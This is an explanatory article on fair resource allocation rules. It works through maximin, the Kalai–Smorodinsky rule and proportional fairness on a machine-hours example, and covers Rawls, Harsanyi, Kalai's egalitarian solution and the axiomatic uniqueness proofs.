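# Maximin, Kalai–Smorodinsky and proportional fairness in resource allocation

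## The allocation problem and three answers to it

A resource allocation problem arises when there is not enough of something, such as machine time, network bandwidth or a medical budget, to satisfy everyone who wants a share. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) describes it as the problem of assigning limited resources to competing tasks or individuals while maximising some objective, such as performance or equity. People disagree about which objective to use. Many divisions waste nothing, including some that give nearly everything to one party, so choosing a single division requires a further rule.

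Maximin, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and proportional fairness are three allocation rules that developed separately. Maximin goes back to the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequality should exist only so far as it improves the lot of the worst-off. Rawls had in mind social institutions and the basic goods that any rational person would want, but Chen and Hooker (2021) point out in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* that the principle can also serve as a general rule for distributing utility. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule comes from *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975), which offered an alternative to the solution for two-person bargaining in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), by the mathematician John Nash. Proportional fairness comes from network engineering. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control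 in communication networks*, used it to characterise the point at which their algorithms for controlling transmission rates settle. Operations research, which applies mathematics to planning decisions, now compares the rules. For instance, *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy, 2015) worked out how much total utility can be lost under each of the three.

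The three rules give different allocations even in a small example. Two agents share a machine that runs for 100 hours. Agent 1 gets 3 units of utility from each hour but has work for only 40 hours. Agent 2 gets 1 unit per hour and could use all 100.

### Agents, utilities and the feasible set

An agent is anyone or anything that receives a share, such as a person, a firm or a stream of data in a network. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent. In applied work, it is often a quantity already in the problem. Chen and Hooker mention profit and negative cost, and their example of choosing which patients to treat on a limited budget uses quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life weighted by the patient's health.

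Bargaining theory derives utility numbers from preferences between gambles. Suppose agent 1 is indifferent between 20 machine-hours for certain and a coin toss between 40 hours and none. Then the utility of 20 hours must be halfway between the other two. If no hours count as 0 and 40 hours as 120, then 20 hours count as 60. Nash shows that a few assumptions about consistent preferences are enough to build a whole scale this way, but that the scale is not unique. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, gives new numbers that describe the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The construction does not establish that one unit of agent 1's utility is as large as one unit of agent 2's. The machine-hours example assumes that the units match, and any sum or comparison across the two agents relies on that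 assumption.

Each division of the hours can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the two agents' utilities. If agent 1 gets *h* hours, at most 40, and agent 2 gets the rest, the utilities are (3*h*, 100 − *h*). Ten hours for agent 1 give (30, 90), and thirty give (90, 70). The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that some allocation can produce, including allocations that leave the machine idle part of the time. Here it is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (0, 100), (120, 60) and (120, 0). It consists of all pairs of non-negative utilities with u₁ ≤ 120 and u₁/3 + u₂ ≤ 100. The first condition comes from agent 1's limit of 40 hours, and the second from the machine's limit of 100 hours.

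Converting hours to utilities discards information. Two quite different situations can produce the same feasible set, and each of the three rules then gives the same answer for both. Who paid for the machine or whose work is more urgent matters only so far as the utility numbers already reflect it. Kıbrıs (2008), in the survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that this feature is called welfarism and that critics of the theory have singled it out.

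The feasible set in the example has two properties that most of the theory assumes. The first is free disposal, which means that it is always possible to lower one agent's utility without changing anyone else's. This holds here because machine hours can go unused. Giving agent 1 its 25 hours and agent 2 only 30 yields (75, 30) and leaves 45 hours idle, which is wasteful but feasible. Free disposal can fail when the agents' utilities are linked. If two flats share one thermostat, for example, turning down the heat for one turns it down for both. Bargaining theorists call a set that satisfies a version of this assumption "comprehensive".

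The other property is convexity. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Divisible goods produce a convex set under the mild condition that each further hour brings an agent no more utility than the hour before. Averaging two divisions of the hours then gives each agent at least the average of its two utilities, and free disposal lets agents discard any excess, so the average point is also in the set. Agent 1 meets the condition, because its first 40 hours bring 3 units each and every later hour brings nothing.

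Lotteries make the set of feasible expected payoffs convex even when the good is indivisible. Suppose agent 1's work were one unbroken job of 40 hours. Without idle time, the only possible outcomes would be (0, 100) and (120, 60). If the agents toss a coin between the two, agent 1 can expect 60 and agent 2 can expect 80, the same payoffs they would get from a guaranteed split of 20 hours and 80 hours if the job were divisible. Kıbrıs gives the example of a couple who cannot agree between the park and the cinema and toss a coin, so that each expects the average of the two payoffs. The lottery matches the split only in expectation, however. After the toss, agent 1 has either everything it wanted or nothing, so someone who cares about final outcomes may not accept the lottery as a substitute.

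Nash requires the feasible set to be convex and compact, but not every study assumes convexity. In the problem that Nicosia and colleagues analyse, each agent brings indivisible items of various sizes, the items must fit within a fixed capacity, and randomization is not allowed, so the feasible set consists of separate points. A compact set has finite extent and includes its boundary, which guarantees that some feasible outcome maximizes any continuous measure, such as the lowest utility or the sum of utilities.

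### What efficiency leaves open

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative makes one agent better off without making another worse off. In the example, this condition excludes leaving hours idle that agent 2 could use, and it excludes giving agent 1 a 41st hour, from which agent 1 would gain nothing. The efficient outcomes are the points on the sloping edge of the feasible set, from (0, 100) to (120, 60). For each hour moved from agent 2 to agent 1 along that edge, agent 2 loses one unit and agent 1 gains three. Pareto efficiency does not rank any of these points above another, even though agent 1 gets no machine time at (0, 100).

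An outcome is weakly Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative makes every agent better off. At (120, 30), agent 1 has its full 40 hours, agent 2 has 30, and the machine is idle for the other 30. This outcome is weakly Pareto efficient because agent 1 is already at its maximum. It is not Pareto efficient, because agent 2 could use the idle hours and reach 60 without making agent 1 worse off. The same is true of all the points directly below (120, 60). A rule that guarantees only weak efficiency can therefore waste utility.

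### Three points of reference

The rules measure outcomes against reference points. The most basic is the disagreement point, which consists of the utilities the agents get if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs illustrates it with the European Union and a candidate country negotiating over the tariff on the Union's exports to that country. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not join. Any party can bring about disagreement by walking away, so no sensible party accepts less than its disagreement utility.

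In many allocation problems nobody negotiates. Nicosia and colleagues assume that a central decision maker picks the division and the agents play no active part. In such problems the disagreement point is better understood as the baseline from which to count gains. Nash sets it to zero, which loses no generality because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. In the machine-hours example the baseline is no machine time, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). If agent 2 had an old machine of its own, good for 20 units, the disagreement point would be (0, 20), and an outcome that left agent 2 with 75 units would count as a gain of only 55.

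The ideal point lists the highest utility each agent could get if only that agent counted. Agent 1 would take 40 hours and get a utility of 120, and Agent 2 would take all 100 hours and get a utility of 100. The ideal point is therefore (120, 100), which is infeasible because it would take 140 hours. Kıbrıs calls it the aspiration point and takes each agent's maximum only over agreements that leave nobody below the disagreement point. That restriction changes nothing in this example because no division of the hours puts anyone below zero.

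The utilitarian optimum is the feasible outcome with the largest sum of utilities. If agent 1 gets *h* hours, the sum is 3*h* + 100 − *h*, or 100 + 2*h*, so every hour given to agent 1 adds 2 to the total until agent 1 runs out of work at 40 hours. The optimum is (120, 60), with a total of 180. It looks fairly balanced only because agent 1's work runs out. If agent 1 could use the machine without limit, the largest sum would come from giving it all 100 hours, for utilities of (300, 0). *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) notes that maximising the sum generally directs resources to the "richer" agents, those who get more utility out of them, and that this can bring efficiency into conflict with fairness. Efficiency here means a high total, which is a much stronger demand than Pareto efficiency. For example, (0, 100) is Pareto efficient, but its total is 100, far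 below the maximum of 180.

### The three rules on the example

Kıbrıs writes that a rule for picking one point from a feasible set can be read as a prediction of what negotiators will agree on, which is how Nash meant his own solution, or as a recommendation of the kind an arbitrator would make. The second reading is the natural one in resource allocation, and the rules differ in what they recommend for the agents.

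The maximin rule selects the outcome whose lowest utility is highest, which gives priority to whoever ends up worst off. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule takes the ratio of each agent's gain to the most that agent could have gained and maximises the smallest of these ratios, on the view that every agent should get the same share of its best possible gain. Proportional fairness selects an outcome from which no feasible change would produce total percentage gains in utility greater than the total percentage losses.

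| Rule | Hours to agent 1 | Hours to agent 2 | Utilities | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 25 | 75 | (75, 75) | 150 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 28.6 | 71.4 | (85.7, 71.4) | 157.1 |
| Proportional fairness | 40 | 60 | (120, 60) | 180 |

All three divisions are Pareto efficient and keep the machine busy for the full 100 hours. Each gives agent 1 at least 25 hours and agent 2 at least 60, so they differ only in how they divide the remaining 15. Maximin gives all 15 to agent 2, proportional fairness gives them all to agent 1, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives most of them to agent 2. Each hour moved from agent 2 to agent 1 adds 2 units to the total, which is 150 under maximin and 180 under proportional fairness.

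Proportional fairness matches the utilitarian optimum in this case because agent 1 can use at most 40 hours. If agent 1 could use all 100 hours, proportional fairness would split the machine's time evenly, for utilities of (150, 50), while maximizing the sum of utilities would give agent 2 nothing.

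## Maximin: raising the worst-off agent

The maximin rule maximises min(u₁, …, uₙ), the lowest utility, over the feasible set. The worst-off agent can change from one outcome to the next. In the machine-hours example, agent 1 is worse off when it gets fewer than 25 hours, and agent 2 is worse off when agent 1 gets more.

A minimum has a kink at the point where the worst-off agent changes, and linear optimisation software cannot handle kinks directly. Chen and Hooker give a reformulation that removes the kink. It adds one variable, *w*, and maximises *w* subject to *w* ≤ uᵢ for every agent *i*. Since *w* can rise only as far as the lowest utility, its largest possible value is the maximin value. If the limits on the resource are linear too, the result is a linear program, a type of problem that software solves reliably even at large sizes. For the machine, the program is:

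maximise *w* subject to *w* ≤ 3*h*, *w* ≤ 100 − *h* and 0 ≤ *h* ≤ 40

Each hour moved to agent 1 raises agent 1's ceiling on *w* by 3 and lowers agent 2's ceiling by 1. The best division is where the two ceilings meet, at 3*h* = 100 − *h*, so agent 1 gets 25 hours and both agents end up with 75. No division does better, because adding a quarter of agent 1's inequality to three quarters of agent 2's cancels the *h* terms and leaves *w* ≤ 75.

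Maximin often equalises utilities, but its aim is to raise the lowest one. Suppose agent 1 had work for only 20 hours and so could never get a utility above 60. The outcomes (60, 60) and (60, 80) would then tie, because the lowest utility is 60 in both. Maximin would need an added tie-breaker, such as leximin, to favour the second.

### Rawls's difference principle

Rawls's difference principle is much narrower than the rule that engineers and economists took from it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, revised from the 1971 edition), Rawls requires inequalities to benefit the worst-off, but only after a society has secured equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. The principle applies to the "basic structure" of society, the major institutions that shape people's prospects from birth. The relevant prospects are those of representative figures, such as the typical unskilled worker,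 rather than named individuals.

Rawls also measures advantage in primary goods rather than utility. These are the basic goods that any rational person would want, mainly rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. His approach only requires identifying the group with the smallest bundle and asking which arrangement that group would prefer, without estimating how much satisfaction people get from these goods. Maximin applied to utilities, by contrast, requires judging whether agent 1 with 25 hours is as well off as agent 2 with 75.

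Rawls's theory concerns the design of institutions. He sets aside what he calls allocative justice, the division of a given stock of goods among definite individuals with known desires. The machine-hours problem is of this kind. If those individuals did not produce the goods and have no prior claims on them, he finds it natural to divide the goods by desire and need, or even to maximise total satisfaction. By that standard, the utilitarian outcome of (120, 60) would be reasonable. Anyone who applies maximin to bandwidth or machine time therefore needs an argument that Rawls did not supply.

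The shared name has added to the confusion. Decision theorists already used "maximin" for the rule that a person facing uncertainty should choose the option whose worst possible result is best. In the book, Rawls therefore avoids using the name for his principle of justice. He adopts it in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), an article for economists, but warns that the criterion of equity and the rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things". He sets out to defend the criterion without relying on the rule.

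### The argument from the original position

The best-known argument for the difference principle draws on the maximin rule for choices under uncertainty. Rawls imagines people in an "original position", who must agree on the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents, tastes or place in it. He observes that his principles are the ones a person would choose if an enemy were to assign their place in society, although the people in the original position do not believe such an enemy exists.

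A table in the book illustrates the rule. Depending on circumstances, one decision brings a loss of $700 or a gain of $800 or $1,200. Another brings a loss of $800 or a gain of $700 or $1,400. A third brings a gain of $500, $600 or $800. Maximin selects the third because its worst result is a gain of $500. The example favors the rule, since the same decision also has the highest average if the three circumstances are equally likely.

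Rawls grants that maximin is a poor guide to most choices under uncertainty. He argues that it becomes reasonable when three conditions hold at once, and that the original position meets all three.

The chooser must have no usable probabilities. The veil hides all the facts from which people could work out their chances of ending up rich or poor. They could still treat every position as equally likely, following the old principle of assigning equal odds to cases nobody can tell apart. Rawls argues that they would reject this, because such an important choice should be based on known facts and because they must be able to justify it to their descendants, who will live with the result.

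The chooser must also care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. Rawls supports this condition by arguing that his principles secure a satisfactory minimum, including equal basic liberties that nobody would trade for more money. The condition therefore depends on his argument that this minimum is satisfactory, which takes up much of the rest of the book.

Finally, the alternatives must have possible outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept. Rawls's example is the principle of utility, which critics have said could justify serfdom or serious losses of liberty if the total benefit were large enough. He does not try to prove that it would, because the possibility is reason enough to reject the principle when people can choose his principles instead.

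These conditions rarely describe an ordinary allocation problem. The two agents sharing the machine know who they are, and neither faces anything like serfdom. The condition about gains above the minimum is especially hard to apply to utilities. If agent 1 cared little for anything beyond 75 units, its utility scale should already flatten out above 75.

Rawls also has an argument that does not involve risk. People who start from equal shares have no reason to refuse an inequality that benefits everyone, but those who gain least can veto it. He rejects maximising a weighted average of the richer and poorer groups' prospects, because any weight on the richer group would favour people whom luck has already favoured. The result depends on what is equal at the start. If the two agents start from equal utilities of 75, agent 2 vetoes any move towards (120, 60), and the maximin allocation stays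 in place. If they start from 50 machine-hours each, agent 1 has 10 hours that it cannot use. Giving those hours to agent 2 moves the utilities from (120, 50) to (120, 60), and agent 1 vetoes any further change. Rawls's own benchmark is an equal division of primary goods, which resembles equal hours more than equal utilities.

### Harsanyi's objection

John Harsanyi described a choice much like the original position in the 1950s, before Rawls did, and drew a utilitarian conclusion from it. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he accepts the veil of ignorance but rejects maximin as the rule for choosing behind it. Someone who followed maximin, he argues, could never cross a street. Suppose a New Yorker must choose between a dull, badly paid local job and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Because the worst result of choosing Chicago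 is death in a plane crash, maximin requires the local job, however unlikely a crash is and however strongly the New Yorker prefers Chicago.

Harsanyi replaces maximin with expected utility. A person behind the veil who has an equal chance, 1/*n*, of becoming each of the *n* members of society expects the average utility, (u₁ + … + uₙ)/*n*, and so always prefers the society where that average is higher. In the machine-hours example, someone with an even chance of being either agent expects 75 under maximin and 90 under the utilitarian division, which gives 45 more units to agent 1 and 15 fewer to agent 2 than maximin does.

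Rawls replies that nothing in the original position supports equal chances. He adds that the average is not one person's expectation in the ordinary sense, because such an expectation weighs outcomes by the chooser's own preferences. Each term in Harsanyi's sum reflects a different person's preferences, and the chooser has no aims of its own to unify the terms.

Harsanyi argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If someone offers you a choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses, your choice reveals which result you consider at least as likely. Likewise, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst position were almost certain, and Harsanyi sees no justification for that belief. He also suggests that equal chances need no evidence if they are read as the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. This reading meets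 Rawls's complaint about missing facts, but it assumes an answer to the question they disagree about, which is whether the worst-off deserve extra weight.

Rawls's and Harsanyi's theories differ less in practice than their dispute suggests. Rawls concedes that people behind the veil might be so averse to risk that the principle of average utility would come close to the difference principle, at least for economic benefits. Harsanyi agrees that the two theories recommend much the same policies in most situations. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1973 that Rawls's position does not differ sharply from a form of utilitarianism that makes modest claims about measuring utility. Harsanyi's case rests on the situations where the recommendations differ, in which he thinks maximin always gives the worse one.

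Harsanyi's main example has one doctor, two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one of them. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi reads the difference principle as giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. Rawls answered in the 1974 article that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", unsuited to how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense" and restated the case as a national choice about scarce medical resources that affects several hundred thousand people.

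Harsanyi is right that the number of people makes no difference to the example. Rawls has a better defence in the book, where he assumes that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities fall within a normal range, so that questions of health care do not arise. The antibiotic example therefore falls outside the theory however many people it involves, and planners who use maximin to divide a medical budget cannot cite Rawls in support.

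### Kalai's egalitarian solution

Bargaining theory offers a defence of equal gains that does not rely on a veil of ignorance. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied solutions that divide the gains from agreement in fixed proportions. Despite the name, these are unrelated to proportional fairness. The egalitarian solution uses equal proportions, so it gives every agent the same gain over the disagreement point, as large as the feasible set allows.

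With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the egalitarian solution gives (75, 75) in the machine-hours example, the same as maximin. The two can differ when the disagreement point is uneven. Suppose again that agent 2 has an old machine worth 20 units, which it would give up on joining the agreement. The feasible set is unchanged, so maximin applied to utility levels still gives (75, 75). The egalitarian solution equalises gains, so 3*h* = 80 − *h*. Agent 1 gets 20 hours and the utilities are (60, 80), a gain of 60 for each agent.

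The main argument for the egalitarian solution is strong monotonicity, an axiom requiring that no agent lose when the feasible set grows and the disagreement point stays the same. The feasible set grows, for example, when an agent with 20 hours of work finds another 20. If new technology or a larger budget adds possibilities and removes none, nobody should have a reason to oppose it. Kalai–Smorodinsky and proportional fairness can both violate this axiom.

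| Rule | Utilities when agent 1 has 20 hours of work | Utilities when agent 1 has 40 hours of work | Change for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (60, 60) | (75, 75) | +15 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (50, 83.3) | (85.7, 71.4) | −11.9 |
| Proportional fairness | (60, 80) | (120, 60) | −20 |

Under the egalitarian solution, agent 2 never gains from the failure of agent 1's business, though agent 2 starts from a much lower utility because the solution stops at equal gains and leaves 20 hours idle. Giving those hours to agent 2 would raise its utility to 80, but it would then lose 5 when agent 1's work grew. Kalai's solution prevents such losses by requiring only weak Pareto efficiency.

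Strong monotonicity forces equal gains when combined with two modest axioms, weak Pareto efficiency and symmetry. Symmetry requires equal gains whenever the agents' positions in the feasible set are interchangeable. By free disposal, the machine's feasible set contains the whole square of outcomes in which neither agent gets more than 75. If that square were the entire feasible set, symmetry and weak efficiency would select (75, 75). Because the true set contains the square, strong monotonicity requires that each agent get at least 75 there too. The only feasible outcome that gives both agents at least 75 is (75, 75).

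Maximin gives up scale invariance, the requirement that changing the units of one agent's utility leave the choice unchanged. If each of agent 1's hours counts as 1 unit instead of 3, maximin gives agent 1 all 40 of the hours it can use, up from 25, even though agent 1's preferences and the machine are the same. Equal gains are meaningful only once the agents' units have been matched, and how to match them is disputed.

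Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, derived equal utilities from a weaker condition. In their model, two agents divide a stock of inputs, and each uses its share privately to produce something. They require Pareto efficiency, equal utilities for agents with identical utility functions, and that neither agent end up worse off when both agents' technologies are at least as good as before. They prove that only the egalitarian solution meets all three requirements. Their result does not assume that the feasible set contains all the relevant information, but it does depend on technologies with increasing returns, where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. If the agents divide one good and their utility functions are concave, so each extra unit is worth no more than the last, a fifty–fifty split also meets all three requirements.

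Chen and Maskin also suggest giving each agent a utility of 1 for the best outcome it can conceive of under any possible technology, and equalising utilities on that scale. Nobody then has to judge whether one agent is better off than another. But the choice of scale still determines how agents are compared, and an agent with grand ideas of what is possible would need more of the resource to reach the same utility.

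### The agent who is expensive to help

Equalizing utilities can greatly reduce total utility when agents differ widely in how much they gain from the resource. Chen and Hooker consider a budget *B* divided among agents, where agent *i* gets a(i) units of utility per unit of the resource. Maximin gives everyone the same utility *u*, because otherwise moving some of the resource from better-off agents to the worst-off would raise the minimum. Agent *i* needs *u*/a(i) units of the resource, and these amounts must add up to *B*, so *u* is *B* divided by the sum of 1/a(i).

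Let *B* be 102, and let the three agents get 1, 1 and 0.01 units of utility from each unit of the resource. The sum of 1/a(i) is 1 + 1 + 100 = 102, so maximin gives each agent 1 unit of utility. The third agent, who might have an incurable disease, uses 100 of the 102 units of the resource. Without that agent, the other two would get 51 each. Total utility is 3 under maximin, compared with a maximum of 102.

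Making the third agent harder to help lowers everyone's utility. If that agent gets 0.001 units of utility per unit of the resource, it receives 101.8 units, nearly the whole budget, and each agent's utility falls to about 0.1. If it gets no utility from the resource, the lowest utility is 0 under every division, so maximin ranks all divisions equally and no longer requires giving that agent anything.

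Rawls anticipated the general worry, noting that it seems extraordinary for the justice of an extra billion dollars for the rich to depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He replies that such cases cannot arise in a society that also guarantees equal liberty, fair opportunity and a competitive economy, since these limit how much the rich can gain without the poorest gaining too. That may be true of whole societies, but it does not rule out such cases in a budget problem, where the price of helping each agent is given.

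Maximin is easier to defend if, like Rawls, we measure advantage by primary goods. If the worst-off agent is the one with the fewest resources, maximin gives all three agents 34 units, regardless of the third agent's poor return on them. The third agent then no longer drains the budget, but this measure ignores the reason for concern about that agent, since a sick person with an average income is not well off.

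Other defenders keep utility as the measure and limit how much the rest must sacrifice. The simplest limit is a cap on what one agent may consume. Chen and Hooker point out that a cap alone can make things worse. With a cap of 20 units, the third agent reaches a utility of only 0.2. Giving everyone 0.2 then satisfies maximin but leaves 81.6 units of the budget unspent. The cap works only with a further rule for distributing the remainder.

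Threshold rules mix maximin with the utilitarian sum. One version follows maximin until this would reduce total utility too much, then switches some agents to the utilitarian standard. Another starts from the utilitarian sum and stops counting an agent's gains once that agent is more than a set amount, Δ, above the lowest utility. With Δ = 20 in the example, the first two agents get about 20.6 each and the third gets 0.61.

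| Way of dividing the 102 units | Units to the third agent | Utilities | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin on utilities | 100 | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Threshold rule with Δ = 20 | 60.8 | (20.6, 20.6, 0.61) | 41.8 |
| Maximin on resources | 34 | (34, 34, 0.34) | 68.3 |
| Cap of 20 units, remainder shared equally | 20 | (41, 41, 0.2) | 82.2 |
| Nothing to the third agent | 0 | (51, 51, 0) | 102 |

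The threshold rule gives the third agent about three fifths of what maximin does and multiplies the other two agents' utility by 20. Setting Δ to zero gives maximin, and a Δ of 51 or more leaves the third agent with nothing. Choosing Δ amounts to deciding how large a gap between the best-off and the worst-off is acceptable.

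## The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule: equal shares of the best each could have

Maximin needs matching units of utility and can let one agent absorb a whole budget. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule avoids both difficulties by comparing ratios instead of utilities. If agent *i* has a disagreement utility of dᵢ and an ideal utility of mᵢ, the rule maximises the smallest of the ratios

(uᵢ − dᵢ) / (mᵢ − dᵢ)

over the feasible set. When the disagreement point is zero, the ratio is simply uᵢ/mᵢ, the fraction of its ideal utility that the agent gets.

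For two agents, the rule uses the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. Everywhere on this line, both agents have the same fraction of their ideal gains, from none at one end to all at the other. The rule picks the last feasible point on the line, which is usually short of the ideal point. In the machine-hours example, the line runs from (0, 0) to (120, 100) and crosses the sloping edge of the feasible set at (85.7, 71.4).

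The same answer comes from a short calculation. If agent 1 gets *h* hours, it has 3*h*/120 of its ideal utility and agent 2 has (100 − *h*)/100 of its own. Extra hours for agent 1 raise one fraction and lower the other, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal:

*h*/40 = 1 − *h*/100

This gives *h* = 200/7, or about 28.6 hours, and each agent gets five sevenths of its ideal utility. Agent 1's rate of 3 units per hour cancels out. Together the agents could use 140 hours, but the machine runs for only 100, so each gets 100/140 of the hours it could use. When each agent values all its usable hours equally, the rule rations hours in proportion to what each could use.

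If the disagreement point isn't zero, the line starts there instead. Suppose again that agent 2 would give up an old machine worth 20 units. Its largest possible gain is then 80, while agent 1's is still 120. Setting 3*h*/120 equal to (80 − *h*)/80 gives agent 1 about 26.7 hours. The utilities are then (80, 73.3), and each agent gets two thirds of its largest possible gain. The old machine raises agent 2's utility by only about 2 units here, compared with 5 under Kalai's egalitarian solution.

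With two agents, the rule always gives each at least half of its best possible gain. They could toss a coin for the right to take their ideal outcome, and each would then expect at least half, so equal shares of at least half are always feasible. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, lists this guarantee, known as midpoint domination, among the rule's properties. Maximin doesn't guarantee this. If agent 1 could use all 100 hours, maximin would still give it only 25, a quarter of its ideal.

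### Four axioms and a uniqueness proof

Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that their rule is the only one for two agents that satisfies Pareto efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity. Scale invariance covers changes of both zero and unit, provided the disagreement point is converted to the new scale. Individual monotonicity means that an agent does not lose when the feasible set grows and the other agent's ideal utility stays the same.

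The rule satisfies the monotonicity axiom. Suppose the feasible set grows, agent 1's ideal utility stays the same and agent 2 loses. Agent 2's ideal utility cannot have fallen, so agent 2 now gets a smaller fraction of it. Agent 1 gets the same smaller fraction of an unchanged ideal, so agent 1 loses too. But the old outcome is still feasible and better for both, which contradicts the choice of the last feasible point on the line.

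Individual monotonicity is weaker than the strong monotonicity that Kalai used to defend equal gains. When agent 1's work grew from 20 to 40 hours, agent 2 lost 11.9 units under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. This does not violate individual monotonicity, because agent 1's ideal utility doubled from 60 to 120. In this case the axiom requires only that agent 1 not lose, and agent 1 gained. Chen and Hooker therefore overstate the property when they write that enlarging the feasible set never reduces anyone's utility.

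To prove uniqueness, we start with any rule that satisfies the four axioms. Scale invariance lets us rescale each agent's utility so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). In the machine-hours example, we divide agent 1's utility by 120 and agent 2's by 100. The line between the two points is the diagonal, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is (*t*, *t*) for some *t*, which is 5/7 in this example.

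Now consider a smaller problem whose feasible set is the convex hull of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (*t*, *t*), the smallest convex set containing those points. Swapping the agents leaves this set unchanged, so symmetry requires equal utilities. Pareto efficiency then requires (*t*, *t*), the best outcome with equal utilities.

This smaller set lies inside the original one. Some feasible outcome gives agent 1 its ideal utility of 1, so free disposal makes (1, 0) feasible, and (0, 1) is feasible for the same reason. The original set is convex, so it also contains the rest of the smaller set. Both sets have the ideal point (1, 1), so individual monotonicity applies to each agent in turn, and each must get at least *t* in the original problem.

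It remains to show that no other feasible outcome gives both agents at least *t*. If *t* is 1, both have their ideal utility. Otherwise, suppose an outcome gave agent 1 exactly *t* and agent 2 more. Mixing in a small chance of (1, 0) would lift agent 1 above *t* and still leave agent 2 above it, so points on the diagonal beyond (*t*, *t*) would be feasible, which is a contradiction. The rule must therefore choose (*t*, *t*), and returning to the original units gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. With three agents the mixing argument fails, because the mixture can push the third agent below *t*, and the rule can then waste utility.

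The proof used free disposal, but the result holds without it. Demuynck (2026), in *Bargaining Solutions*, first adds to the feasible set every outcome that lies between the disagreement point and a feasible outcome. This changes neither the ideal point nor the efficient outcomes. Neither agent loses from the addition, by monotonicity, and neither can gain, because the original choice was already efficient, so the choice stays the same.

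The theorem also holds under a weaker monotonicity axiom than Kalai and Smorodinsky assumed. Roth (1979) points out in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* that the proof compares only two sets with the same ideal point, so it is enough to require that nobody lose when the feasible set grows and everyone's ideal utility stays the same. He calls this condition restricted monotonicity. Someone who rejects the rule must therefore give up this mild condition or one of the other three axioms, usually scale invariance, which the egalitarian solution violates.

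### The expansion that hurts one agent

Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains, also satisfies the first three axioms. In place of monotonicity it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that removing unchosen outcomes does not change the choice. Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to how Nash's solution behaves when the feasible set grows. *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015), a set of notes on their paper, gives an example.

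In the first problem, the feasible set is the hull of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.75). In the second, it is the hull of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0.7). The ideal point is (1, 1) in both. The second set contains the first, and it lets agent 2 get more at every positive utility that agent 1 might insist on. If agent 1 insists on 0.9, for example, agent 2 can get at most 0.3 in the first problem and 0.73 in the second.

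The upper edge of the larger set is u₂ = 1 − 0.3u₁. Along this edge, agent 2 loses only 0.3 units of utility for each unit agent 1 gains, so the product u₁u₂ keeps rising until agent 1 reaches its maximum of 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects the point where the two utilities are equal, at u₁ = u₂ = 1/1.3.

| Rule | Utilities in the smaller set | Utilities in the larger set | Change for agent 2 |
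|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0.7) | −0.05 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.769, 0.769) | +0.019 |

Agent 2 can understandably object to the Nash solution, which gave it less even though all its options improved and agent 1's best outcome did not. The individual monotonicity axiom rules this out.

The complaint is more persuasive as a bargaining move than as an argument about fairness. Chen and Hooker doubt that monotonicity is always desirable, since an enlargement may let one agent gain a great deal at a small loss to another. In the example, the Nash solution raises agent 1's utility by a quarter of its ideal and lowers agent 2's by a twentieth of its ideal, whereas under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both gain about 2 per cent.

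Rachmilevitch notes that among rules satisfying the three shared axioms, only the Nash solution also satisfies independence and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also satisfies monotonicity. The two rules disagree on problems as simple as the larger set above, so no rule satisfies all five axioms, and anyone who accepts the shared three has to give up either independence or monotonicity.

### Raiffa's arbiter and Gauthier's bargainers

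Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, proposed the rule in 1953 as a scheme for an impartial arbiter, before its axioms were formulated. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, notes that it is also known as Raiffa's solution. Roth lists other discoverers. The psychologist Helmut Crott arrived at it in 1971 from experiments on bargaining, and a 1976 Russian article credits the game theorist Germeier.

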